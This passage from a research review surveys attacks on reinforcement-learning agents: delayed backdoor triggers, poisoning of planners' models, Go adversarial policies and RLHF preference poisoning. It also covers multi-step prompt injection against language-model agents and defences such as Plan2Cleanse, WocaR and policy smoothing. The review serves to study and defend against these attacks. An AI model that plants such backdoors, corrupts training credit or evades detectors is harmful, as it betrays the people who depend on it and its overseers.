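The solution is to make each change proportional to |δᵢ|. Suppose two steps have errors of 1 and 7 and the budget *C* is 50. Changes of 1 and 7 use up the budget (1² + 7² = 50) and give a total of 50 (1×1 + 7×7), while two equal changes of 5 also use it up but give only 40 (5×1 + 5×7). This assumes that damage grows in proportion to the size of each change and that the error is a good measure of a step's influence. The error reflects only one step of experience, so it can be small even if that step greatly affects what happens later.

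The published results cover a simulated walking robot, Walker2d, with four learning algorithms and seven attack settings for each. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with a local one that also targets steps with large errors but allows the same maximum change at each. Their table shows that their method did more damage in 27 of the 28 cases, although they write that it did so in all of them. The exception was one setting for an algorithm called CQL, where the local method lowered the score from 3,718 to 859 and theirs lowered it only to 924.

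Choosing the right steps seems to matter more than dividing the budget unevenly among them. In another CQL setting, the agent scored 2,129 when the attack changed randomly chosen steps, 929 under the local method, and 681 under the new method. Most of the extra damage compared with random selection therefore came from choosing steps with large errors, which the local method already did. Qiu and colleagues also say their attack evades detection, but report no results from a detector.

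### Language models

Language models are also trained with rewards, but their training often involves little credit assignment over time for an attacker to corrupt. In many methods for training on human preferences, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is one action. The answer doesn't lead to another state, so the algorithm doesn't have to determine which of several actions earned the reward.

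*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who reverses some of the labels that record which of two answers people preferred. For the simple models it analyses, each reversed label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned. The attacker only has to find a set of labels whose shifts add up to the desired change. This attacker gains nothing by following the learner's progress, unlike the attacker on the five-state line.

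An attacker has more to corrupt when a model acts over many turns, for example by searching for information, writing code and running tests, and receives one reward at the end. A common training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and can give every part of an attempt the same advantage. If two of four attempts earn 1 for succeeding and the others earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives every step in a successful attempt an advantage of 1 and every step in a failed one an advantage of −1. A harmful step that appears only in the successful attempts therefore receives as much credit as the step that solved the task.

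An attacker might therefore be able to reinforce a harmful step by making it coincide with success, without changing the final reward. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to examine an attack that corrupts credit between turns in this way. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that customers of a training service can undo a model's safety training by supplying a harmful reward function, but this attack changes which responses earn a reward, not which turn receives the credit.

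*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes two other ways to poison a model during training. One uses false preference data. The other tricks a teacher agent into following a planted instruction, so that a student model trained on recordings of the teacher learns to do the same. The student learns the harmful step by copying it, so no reward has to reinforce it. Estimating credit separately for each turn might make it harder to reinforce a harmful step just because the task succeeded, but it would also give attackers another set of estimates to distort.

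## Can an attack be triggered at one time and do its harm at another?

An attacker may want a delay between the attack and the harm, either to get away or to hide the cause. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of making a self-driving truck full of explosive fuel crash five seconds after the attack, so that the attacker has time to escape. The paper's "time-bomb" attack alters one observation to change an action several steps later, and leaves the observations in between unaltered.

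### One false image and a later action

A single false image can affect later actions in several ways. If the agent receives four stacked frames, a false frame stays in its input for three more steps. A recurrent network may retain information about it for longer. The false image may also change the agent's immediate action, which leads to different states and so to different actions later. If the agent's only memory is its four stacked frames, any effect more than three steps later must come from these different states.

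The attacker in these tests could only watch the victim play. Zhao and colleagues recorded 500 episodes and trained a network on them to predict the victim's next ten actions. It predicted them with 82% accuracy in Space Invaders and 97% in Pong. They used this network to calculate a change to the current frame that should alter the action at a chosen later step. They had trained the network on one type of agent, and they tested the altered frames on two others.

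With ε = 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attack worked better in Space Invaders than in Pong, and better against the simpler of the two agents. Success rates stayed above 70% for every agent and game only when ε was above 0.7. That is a very large change, since ε = 0.5 is already enough to turn any image a uniform grey.

The success rate also measures less than the truck example suggests. It counts how often the later action changed, but an agent will often act differently once a game has taken a different course. If an agent chose evenly among six actions, its choices in two unrelated games would differ five times out of six. To crash a truck, an attacker must cause a particular action at a particular moment. Zhao and colleagues note that sending the agent on a different course often does little harm to its score.

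### Comparing attacks with random noise

Zhao and colleagues also used their network to attack the victim's score directly, and compared two gradient attacks with random noise of the same size. In Cartpole, a simple balancing task, the gradient attacks changed the victim's action more often than noise did. But in all three games, they lowered the score barely more than noise did. The researchers conclude that earlier studies should have included random noise as a baseline.

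Like the attack by Huang and colleagues, these attacks aimed only to change the victim's action, so they could change more actions than noise did without reducing the victim's reward any further. They also relied on an imitation of the victim, which probably became less accurate as the attack pushed the game into situations missing from the recordings. A white-box attacker that plans, such as PA-AD, has neither problem, so the result doesn't show that attacks on agents are generally no better than noise.

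### Agents that remember a trigger

A backdoor gives the attacker more control over what happens later, because the attacker can use rewards during training to teach the agent how to behave after the trigger has gone. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) describes a recurrent agent trained this way, which crosses a grid full of holes and sees only the squares next to it. The agent normally walks to a destination at the top right. If a coloured patch appears in its view for a single step, it heads for the top left instead, even though the patch never reappears.

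The table shows how often agents reached the correct destination, meaning the user's destination when the trigger is absent and the attacker's when it is present. Both agents had trained on a 17 × 17 grid with 30 holes.

| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11 × 11 | 11 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 90.6% |
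| 19 × 19 | 19 | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 23 × 23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

On the empty 23 × 23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's destination without any trigger. The researchers found that an ordinary series of observations had activated the backdoor by accident. All 1,000 trials on that grid were identical, so this is one failure, but it could reveal the backdoor.

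When the trigger appeared, some of the agent's memory cells shifted and stayed that way. Changing those cells by hand made the agent switch destinations, but it still avoided the holes. A defender could therefore monitor the memory for lasting shifts. But Yang and colleagues warn that a clean agent may also need them, for example to remember that it is partway through a long detour.

They also suggest that a backdoor could have an incubation period, with no visible change until the agent faces a critical decision. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) built something close to this in *Backdoors in DRL*. Their agent sees a ball or a key in its starting room, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the far end. In one version, the trigger is a pattern of colours on three wall squares in the starting room, and the agent goes wrong only when it chooses.

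The backdoored agents chose correctly every time without the trigger and wrongly every time with it. But Ashcraft and colleagues selected only agents that met this standard, so the result shows that such a backdoor is possible but doesn't show how reliably an attacker can create one. Early versions often reacted to colour patterns that only resembled the trigger. To reduce this, the researchers added training rooms with similar patterns, in which the agent had to behave normally.

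### Triggers that no single observation contains

A defender might still spot a coloured patch or an unusual wall in the one observation that shows it. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead defines a trigger by how several observations relate to each other. The attacker writes conditions on pairs of values and joins them with "and", "or" and "if–then–else".

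Their victim is a recurrent agent that assigns jobs to ten virtual machines in a simulated cloud computing service. The attacker could be a customer who chooses the sizes of a few jobs. One of the four triggers they tested covers five jobs in a row:

- The second job is 20 to 20.8 units larger than the first.
- The third is 3.5 to 8 units smaller than the second.
- The fourth is 22.5 to 25 units smaller than the second.
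- If the third is more than 6 units smaller than the second, the fifth is 43 to 50 units larger than the fourth. Otherwise, it is 85 to 90 units smaller.

For example, jobs of 190, 210.5, 203.5, 187 and 232 units meet all the conditions. Job sizes in the simulation average 200 with a standard deviation of 20, so none of the five stands out.

During training, the attacker replaces each reward *r*, which lies between 0 and 1, with 1 − *r* for three to seven steps after the trigger. The agent learns to schedule badly for that long and then return to normal. Averaged over the published table, the attack succeeded after 97.8% of triggers, and without a trigger the backdoored agents kept about 97.5% of a clean agent's performance. The abstract swaps these two figures. Any fall in performance, however small, counts as a success.

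The five-job trigger was the hardest to learn, and its success rate was only 91% at the lightest workload. In their main tests, Yu and colleagues kept all triggers and effects under ten steps because the network's memory is limited. They also tried one trigger with an effect lasting 42 steps, and the longer effect did more damage. Some of their other triggers are easier to detect. One needs a job 90 to 100 units larger than the job before it, and a jump of at least 90 would occur by chance about once in 1,400 pairs. A monitor that compared each job with the previous one could flag such a jump.

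### Another player's behaviour as the trigger

In a game or in traffic, an attacker can show the victim a trigger by behaving in a certain way. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) tested this in *BACKDOORL*, using contests between two simulated robots. The trigger was the opponent standing still for a short time. They trained one agent to win and another to lose as quickly as possible, then trained a recurrent victim to imitate the winning agent normally and the losing agent after the trigger. The victim has to lose quickly because its memory of the trigger fades.

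| Game | Clean agent's wins | Victim's wins, no trigger | Victim's wins, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged robots) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Without the trigger, the backdoor had little effect on performance except in Sumo, where it lowered the win rate by about 7 points.

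Fewer wins didn't always mean more losses. In Run to Goal with humanoids, the victim's losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8% after the trigger, while draws rose from 0.7% to 69.3%. Wang and colleagues didn't report how a clean agent does against an opponent that stands still, so the opponent's pause may have caused some of these draws.

Longer triggers generally worked better but were easier to notice. With the four-legged robots, the victim won 40.9% of games after a 5-step trigger and 5.0% after a 100-step one. Retraining the victim on 1,000 normal games raised its win rate after the trigger by 7 to 15 points in three of the contests but lowered it by 5 in the fourth. Normal games seldom contain the trigger, so the victim gets little training to respond to it differently. A later attack, *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), adds a network that learns when the opponent should perform the trigger, so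 that the opponent gains as much as possible while spending little time on the trigger.

One compromised agent can also cause its team to fail. In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) planted a backdoor in one of eight cooperating marines in the video game StarCraft. The trigger is an enemy unit that moves back and forth for five steps, staying almost level with the marine while its distance alternates between about 9 and 6 units. For the next 20 steps, the marine tries to harm its own team. In one game, it walked away from the fight but stayed in sight, and two teammates moved out of position or stopped attacking.

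The trigger cut the team's win rate from about 96% to 8% or 9% under two training algorithms, VDN and QMIX. The researchers report these relative falls, 91.6% and 90.7%, as attack success rates. Without the trigger, the win rate changed by less than 4%. During training, they reversed the team's reward after the trigger and rewarded the marine for changing its teammates' next actions. Reversing the reward alone gave success rates of 79% and 69%, so much of the damage came from the marine's own bad play. The effect lasts for most of the game, since one normal game ended after 31 steps.

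### Searching for trigger sequences

Many defences examine one input at a time, for example by covering part of an image and checking whether the agent changes its action. This can reveal a suspicious patch, but not a trigger that consists of a sequence of ordinary job sizes or an opponent's brief pause. By the time the agent does something harmful, its current observation may contain no trigger. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with eight earlier defences. Only three of those cover triggers performed by another agent, and all three retrain the victim.

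Plan2Cleanse leaves the victim unchanged and searches for the trigger in a simulator. The defender takes the attacker's side and looks for a series of opponent actions that minimises the victim's return:

1. It builds a tree of possible action sequences, simulating how the victim responds to each.
2. At each point, it either tries a random new action or one similar to the most damaging action so far.
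3. It passes the damage found later in a sequence back to the earlier actions, so the search concentrates on promising openings.
4. It replays the worst sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure.

The table shows how often the search found a trigger within 1,000 simulated episodes. PolicyCleanse is an older method that trains an agent to look for triggers. In the mobile network, a malicious phone triggers a backdoor in the program that assigns connections and power.

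| Victim | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, responsive backdoor | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, moderately responsive | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, rarely responsive | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

A search for damaging behaviour could also find ordinary weaknesses, but this one found no triggers in clean agents. In backdoored agents, the sequences it found were closer to the real triggers than normal behaviour was.

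Plan2Cleanse can also respond while the agent is running. If an opponent's action resembles part of a known trigger, Plan2Cleanse simulates alternatives to the victim's next action and uses the best one. With humanoids, this raised the victim's win rate after the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent's win rate was 47.0%, so some of the gain probably came from planning ahead rather than from neutralising the backdoor. With four-legged robots, the win rate was 31.3%, lower than PolicyCleanse's 40.3%.

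Computing each corrected action took about 2,000 simulated steps for the robots but only about 50 for the mobile network. Those 50 steps took 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many of the network's decisions. The defender needs a reasonably accurate simulator for both parts of the method, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers.

Long delays would be harder for Plan2Cleanse to handle. Its search looked only 10 steps ahead for the humanoids and the network, and 60 for the four-legged robots, so it could miss a trigger whose harm came later, as in the corridor task. Replacing an action also doesn't clear a recurrent victim's memory. If that memory still holds the trigger after the opponent returns to normal play, the victim may keep taking losing actions once Plan2Cleanse stops correcting it.

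## Are agents that plan ahead easier or harder to attack?

Plan2Cleanse searches possible futures to protect an agent that doesn't search for itself, but some agents do their own searching. A planning agent simulates what would follow from different actions and takes the one with the best predicted result. A reactive agent instead passes its observation through a network and takes the action the network scores highest.

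The search usually has to stop before the task ends, so after *H* steps the agent falls back on an estimated value for the state it has reached, *s′*. It scores a plan as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴV(s′).

With γ = 0.9 and a search of ten steps, an error of 10 in V changes the score by only about 3.5. Planning should therefore make an agent harder to mislead, because the search can correct a bad initial estimate. But the simulated states and rewards come from a model, whose errors can build up from step to step. The search also misses harm after step *H* unless V reflects it.

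The board game Go is a good place to test this. The program is given the exact rules, so its model has no errors. But the only reward comes at the end of the game and isn't discounted, so an error in the value estimate V doesn't shrink as the search gets deeper.

### Meaningless stones

The strongest Go programs combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network assigns each move a prior probability based on how promising it looks, and estimates the chance of winning from each position. Each visit (or simulation) follows promising moves to a new position, evaluates it, and updates the estimates for the moves that led there.

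Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two stones to Go positions, placing them where they made no difference to the outcome. The attack succeeded on a game if, in at least one position, the added stones made the program switch from a good move to a losing one. The table shows the results for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, on 19 games.

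| Simulations per move | Games with a success, one stone | Games with a success, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 16 | 19 |
| 5 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 18 | 19 |
| 25 | 15 | 19 |
| 50 | 4 | 13 |

A very short search did not protect the agent. If the stones lower the prior probability of the right move to almost zero, the search uses its few simulations on other moves. With 50 simulations, the attack was much harder and the remaining mistakes were subtler. Amateur players could recognise all the sampled mistakes that networks made without search, but only 70% of those made with search.

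One cause involves time. Lan and colleagues noticed that the network relies too much on the most recent move. When they averaged its preferences over two orderings of the recent moves that left the same stones on the board, still without search, the one-stone attack succeeded in about 11 games instead of 16.

### An opponent that sets traps

An opponent in a real game can't add stones to the board at will. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained to win using only legal moves. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

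| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. More search did help KataGo, although the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

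The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. It often detects the threat only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it.

An earlier adversary was much easier to stop. It tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points, then passed too, which ended the game. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search, but never when it searched with 32 or more visits. The loss comes one move after the mistake, so even a shallow search can find it.

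### Misjudgement and depth

In Go, a player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the network counts liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, it could count the same liberties several times. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept the rest similar, KataGo no longer misjudged them. Wu was more than 70% confident that the cause was this kind of network combined with the rarity of large rings in KataGo's training games.

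This is simply a misjudgement of the current position, but search depth affects how long it lasts. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions where KataGo, searching with about 1,600 visits, had lost its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. In five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

The adversary's traps were also deeper against a KataGo that searched more. In 25 games the adversary won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to escape. In 25 wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. If each position has five moves worth considering, two extra moves multiply the number of sequences to check by 25. But the games with 1,600 visits used an older adversary. A deep search also avoids many shallow traps,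 so some of the difference may come from which games the adversary won.

However, depth can't be the main problem. It helps the attacker mainly because the network is already wrong. In six of the positions, the capture was only three moves away, but KataGo didn't find the right move in any of them with 5,000 visits, and one needed more than a million. A three-move search should be easy, so the network must have been directing visits away from the right moves or misevaluating the positions they led to.

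### Whether the defences held

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions with rings to its training games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly.

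| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
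| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each kind of adversarial training worked well against the attacks included in it, but not against new versions of them. The transformer's failure is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that concerns the type of network, but it remains plausible that the agents failed because rings were rare in training.

Search seems to be a better defense once the network has learned something about rings. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round victim at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. In contrast, the original adversary still won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. The final-round adversary shows that search does not fully protect even the trained victim.

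The gift attack has more to do with time. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently so that it can take one back. But the rules forbid a move that recreates an earlier position, so KataGo can't recapture, and an adversary group that should have died survives. Whether the recapture is legal depends on the history of the game, not just the current board. KataGo's input marks moves that this rule currently forbids, but to avoid the gift, KataGo has to foresee the ban before giving up the stones.

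*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of annotated games, suggests that KataGo doesn't search closely enough around the gift to detect the disaster. A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the work, suggests that the attack pushes the collapse beyond what the network can predict. Neither explanation has been tested directly. A Go expert who copied the attack succeeded when KataGo used one visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed, which is consistent with a weakness that more search can fix.

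### Giving a planner the wrong model

An attacker who can change the planner's model doesn't need to hide anything beyond the planner's search depth. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues studied a planner that finds the policy with the highest average reward per step in whatever MDP it is given. The attacker alters the rewards or the transition probabilities so that its chosen policy beats every other policy by at least ε.

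With 100 states and two actions in each, there are about 10³⁰ other policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker has to check only the 100 that differ from the target policy in a single state. If it leaves the rewards for target actions alone, it must lower the reward for each other action by

(ρ′ − ρ + ε) / μ,

or by nothing if this is negative. Here ρ is the average reward under the target policy, ρ′ is the average if the agent takes the other action in that one state, and μ is the share of time it would then spend there.

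Suppose the target policy earns 0.4 per step and the other action would raise this to 0.5. If the agent would spend a quarter of its time in that state, a margin of 0.1 requires a cut in reward of (0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1) / 0.25 = 0.8. If it would spend only a twentieth of its time there, the cut has to be 4, because a penalty the agent rarely incurs has little effect on its long-run average.

An attacker who can change the rewards by any amount can always produce the target policy, but changing the transitions may not be enough. For example, if every state and action gives the same reward, it makes no difference where the agent goes. In a test with four states, the transition attack became impossible for margins above 0.85. When the attack is possible, the attacker can leave the target actions unchanged and make other actions lead more often to the state with the lowest value under the target policy.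 The Daze backdoor also punishes disobedience through what happens next.

A better planner is no defence here, because it more reliably finds the best policy in the false model, which is the policy the attacker wants.

### Hiding which model is true

A planner that knows about the attack might be able to reverse it. For example, if the attacker always swaps left and right, the planner can swap them back. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) use ideas from information theory to prevent such reversals in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*.

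Suppose the environment works in one of two ways, each equally likely. Before training, the attacker tosses a coin and shows the victim one of the two versions, regardless of which is true. The victim then learns nothing about the truth, even if it knows exactly how the attack works. Lu and colleagues prove that its expected loss is at least

d × P,

where *P* is the probability that the victim's best guess about the true version is wrong (here one half), and *d* is a lower limit on the loss from following any policy other than the best one for that version. In an example with three states, the victim's best plan lost about 44% of the value it could have had if it knew the truth.

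The attacker doesn't need the coin toss, because always showing the same version would also reveal nothing. With the costs that Lu and colleagues assign to each deception in their example, this would also lower the average cost from 0.875 to 0.75.

Consistency over time matters more if the attacker sometimes has to show the truth. Suppose it shows the true version with 70% probability. If it chose again at every step, the victim could work out the truth from how often each version appeared. The victim gets only one clue if the attacker chooses once and keeps to that choice throughout training.

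The attack is "invincible" only while the victim has no source of information besides its training. The proof assumes that the victim chooses its policy based on what it saw there. An agent that kept learning in the real environment could notice that its actions didn't have the expected effects.

### Learned world models

Outside games, a planner usually has to learn its model, called a world model, from data. This model can mislead the planner even without an attacker, because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score and so favours plans that the model overrates. If 1,000 plans all have a true score of 0 and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest predicted score will average about 3.2, compared with about 1.5 for ten plans.

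*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) treats such plans as adversarial examples that the planner creates for itself, and measures how often two standard planning methods produce them. It also cites an earlier case in which the predicted return stayed high as planning continued, but the true return fell. So more planning doesn't always make an agent safer, though it usually did in Go.

Attackers can exploit this dependence on predictions. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) proposes "dynamic shift attacks", which alter a world model's predictions so that the attacker's policy looks best. The attack is similar to Rakhsha and colleagues' but targets a neural network. It could also lead developers who evaluate a policy inside the world model to approve the behaviour the attacker wants.

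*TRAP* (2026) comes closest to attacking the plan itself. When its trigger is present, it interferes with how the agent ranks the futures it has imagined. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) makes imperceptible changes to the image that shows a planner its goal. An attacker who changes the goal could misdirect a series of actions without altering any later observation.

Most of this work is very recent. *TRAP* describes the security of agents that plan with a model as relatively underexplored, because most research covers agents without one. Tools for testing planning agents are now appearing, including *ARB4WM* and *WMAttack* (2026), which automates the search for attacks. As a defence, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) trains the model on deliberately disturbed examples, which made the search for good action sequences more stable.

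### Language-model agents with long tasks

Agents built on language models may complete a task in dozens of steps, such as reading messages, looking up records and making payments. An attacker can spread a harmful request over several steps so that no single message looks suspicious. *AgentLAB* (2026) tests agents against such attacks. It uses one language model to plan the attack, another to carry it out and adapt to the agent's responses, and a third to judge whether it has succeeded.

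*AgentDoG2* (2026) includes a similar test with 30 long tasks, in which an attacking agent follows a stored plan but adjusts it as the victim works. The recorded failures include "intent drift", where the victim gradually moves away from its original goal.

These attacks work mainly through what the agent reads, and few studies seem to manipulate the plan directly. This matters for defence because an attacker can choose when the agent reads each piece of a harmful request, but can't change where that piece came from. *ROPE* (2026) restricts what an agent may do with a value according to the value's source, and it stopped every one of *AgentLAB*'s multi-step injection attacks in tests with three language models. Agents using *ROPE* completed only 41% to 47% of their tasks under attack, but those using the other defences that stopped every attack completed at most 35%.

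## Can a defender use time as well?

The best argument for defending an agent one step at a time is that false observations can affect an episode only by changing the agent's decisions. An attacker can plan ahead and wait for the best moment, but if the agent would take the same action at each step whichever observation the attacker is allowed to show it, the episode unfolds as it would have without the attack.

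Some agents meet this standard. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained agents on Atari games to keep their preferred action when an attacker changes every pixel by up to 1/255. For each frame in 50 test episodes, they calculated whether any such change could alter the agent's action. In Pong and Freeway none could, so planning and timing could not have helped an attacker. The calculation ruled out a change of action for 98.4% of frames in Bank Heist, but only 47.5% in Road Runner.

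### A bound on the loss over an episode

For agents whose decisions can change, Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the total damage. Let V(s) be the agent's undisturbed value and W(s) its value under the strongest attack. Let D be the largest share of probability that a false observation can move from some actions to others in any one state. Then

V(s) − W(s) ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R D,

where R is the size of the largest reward. D describes single decisions, yet the bound holds for the whole episode, however cleverly the attacker plans.

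With γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 19,802RD. If rewards are never negative, the attacker can't take away more than the maximum return of 100R, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.005. For an agent that always takes its top-ranked action, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound either rules out any loss or is almost 200 times the highest possible return.

The squared term allows for mistakes with lasting consequences. An attacker has about a hundred steps at which to change a decision, and each change could deprive the agent of about a hundred steps of reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, for a value of 100, and an attacker can give it a 0.5% chance of a wrong action at each step. The agent loses 0.5 if a wrong action forfeits only that step's reward, and about 33 if it ends all future reward. The bound is 99 in both cases because it does not depend on whether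 the agent can recover.

The guarantee is therefore valid but often too loose to use. It also covers only false observations within a per-step budget, so it doesn't apply to late signals or corrupted training. It is still a good reason to train agents to react less to small changes, although the earlier tests on Ant showed that such agents can still be vulnerable to planned attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* reports the same pattern in Bank Heist with changes of up to 3/255. One such agent scored 1,245 without an attack and 1,176 under a gradient attack, but only 489 under the planning attack PA-AD.

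### Training for the worst case

The same paper explains the gap with an example in which two routes home earn the same reward, but one passes close to a bomb. A step-by-step defence limits how far an attacker can push the agent off its route, but it doesn't teach the agent to take the safer one. To learn that, the agent has to know what each action is worth if the attack continues.

WocaR, the paper's defence, estimates this with a modified Bellman equation:

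Q(s, a) = r + γ min Q(s′, a′),

averaged over the possible next states. The minimum, like the maximum in TCRL's estimate of future cost, is over every action that a false observation within ε could induce. In the earlier two-move example, an undisturbed agent earns 17 by going left and 13 by going right, while the worst-case values are 6 and 13. An agent that learns to go right gives up 4 points when nobody attacks and gains 7 when somebody does, provided that the attacker can't turn it left.

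WocaR calculates limits on the policy network's output to find the actions an attacker could cause, then learns the worst-case values from steps the agent has already recorded, so it doesn't need to train an attacker. The limits may include actions that no attacker could cause, so the method leans towards caution. But the values aren't a guarantee, because the trained network that supplies them can be wrong.

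WocaR also weights each state by the gap between its highest and lowest action values, so the defence concentrates on the moments when a well-timed attack would come. In Pong, for example, the weight is high when the ball is near the paddle.

Under PA-AD, the WocaR agent scored 754 in Bank Heist, compared with 489 for the step-by-step defence. On the Walker robot, WocaR needed about half the training steps of an agent trained in alternation with PA-AD, and its worst score was 20% higher. The WocaR agent lowered its body, while the other agent hopped on one leg, which may mean it had adapted too closely to one attacker.

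### Training against an attacker

Simply adding attacks to training can make an agent perform much worse. When Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked the Hopper robot in half of its training steps, its score without attacks fell from 3,168 to 174. Schott and colleagues (2026) used the narrow bridge to show that a disturbance of fixed strength can also make the task impossible in places, and the agent then gets no useful feedback.

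They therefore adjust the attack's strength from state to state so that the agent can still recover a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and the normal return. For example, if an action is normally worth 100 but only 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.3 limits the attack so that the agent can still achieve at least 44. In a small grid world, an agent trained for the full worst case avoided the path to the goal, while an agent trained with α = 0.3 reached the goal. Agents trained with intermediate values of α also did better across a range of attack strengths than agents trained at one fixed strength.

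Zhang and colleagues (2021) alternate between training an attacker that considers the whole episode and training the agent to withstand it. But the attacker has to practise against each new version of the agent, which roughly doubles the number of steps needed. GRAD needs even more steps because it trains growing populations of agents and attackers.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, remove the attacker's practice. Because the game is zero-sum, the attacker's value function is the agent's worst-case value with the sign reversed. The agent's own estimates are then enough to judge a false observation *ŝ*. The most harmful one is roughly the one with the lowest

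Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a),

where *Q* already allows for later attacks. In practice, the simulated attacker spreads its choices over several harmful observations instead of always using the worst. Because no separate attacker has to learn from fresh experience, the agent can train on old steps from a replay buffer.

### Guarantees for a whole episode

A guarantee that each decision will stay the same under attack fails if even one can change, including an unimportant one such as a move in Pong while the ball is far away. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues thought it impossible to guarantee the total reward in most tasks. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes a way to do so by adding random noise to everything the agent observes.

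Their attacker has one budget for the episode. If δₜ is the perturbation at step *t*, the attacker has to satisfy

√(Σ ‖δₜ‖²) ≤ B,

and can divide the budget among the steps as it likes, adapting to what has happened so far. The agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each number in its observation. If it then reaches a given score with probability *p* when nobody attacks, it still does so under any permitted attack with probability at least

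Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Suppose the agent wins a round of Pong 95% of the time with the noise. An attacker with a budget of σ can't push this below 74%, and one with a budget of 2σ can't push it below 36%.

The guarantee works because unlucky noise could have produced the same episodes as a small disturbance, so the results with and without an attack can't differ too much. Kumar and colleagues prove that the worst case is an attacker that uses its whole budget on one number in the first observation. Saving the budget for a better moment can't take the agent below the guaranteed level.

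The experiments covered single rounds of Pong, which last about 100 steps, and three other tasks. In Pong and Cartpole, the defended agent's guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under attack. When attacked, the defended agents did much better than guaranteed, though the attack may have been weak.

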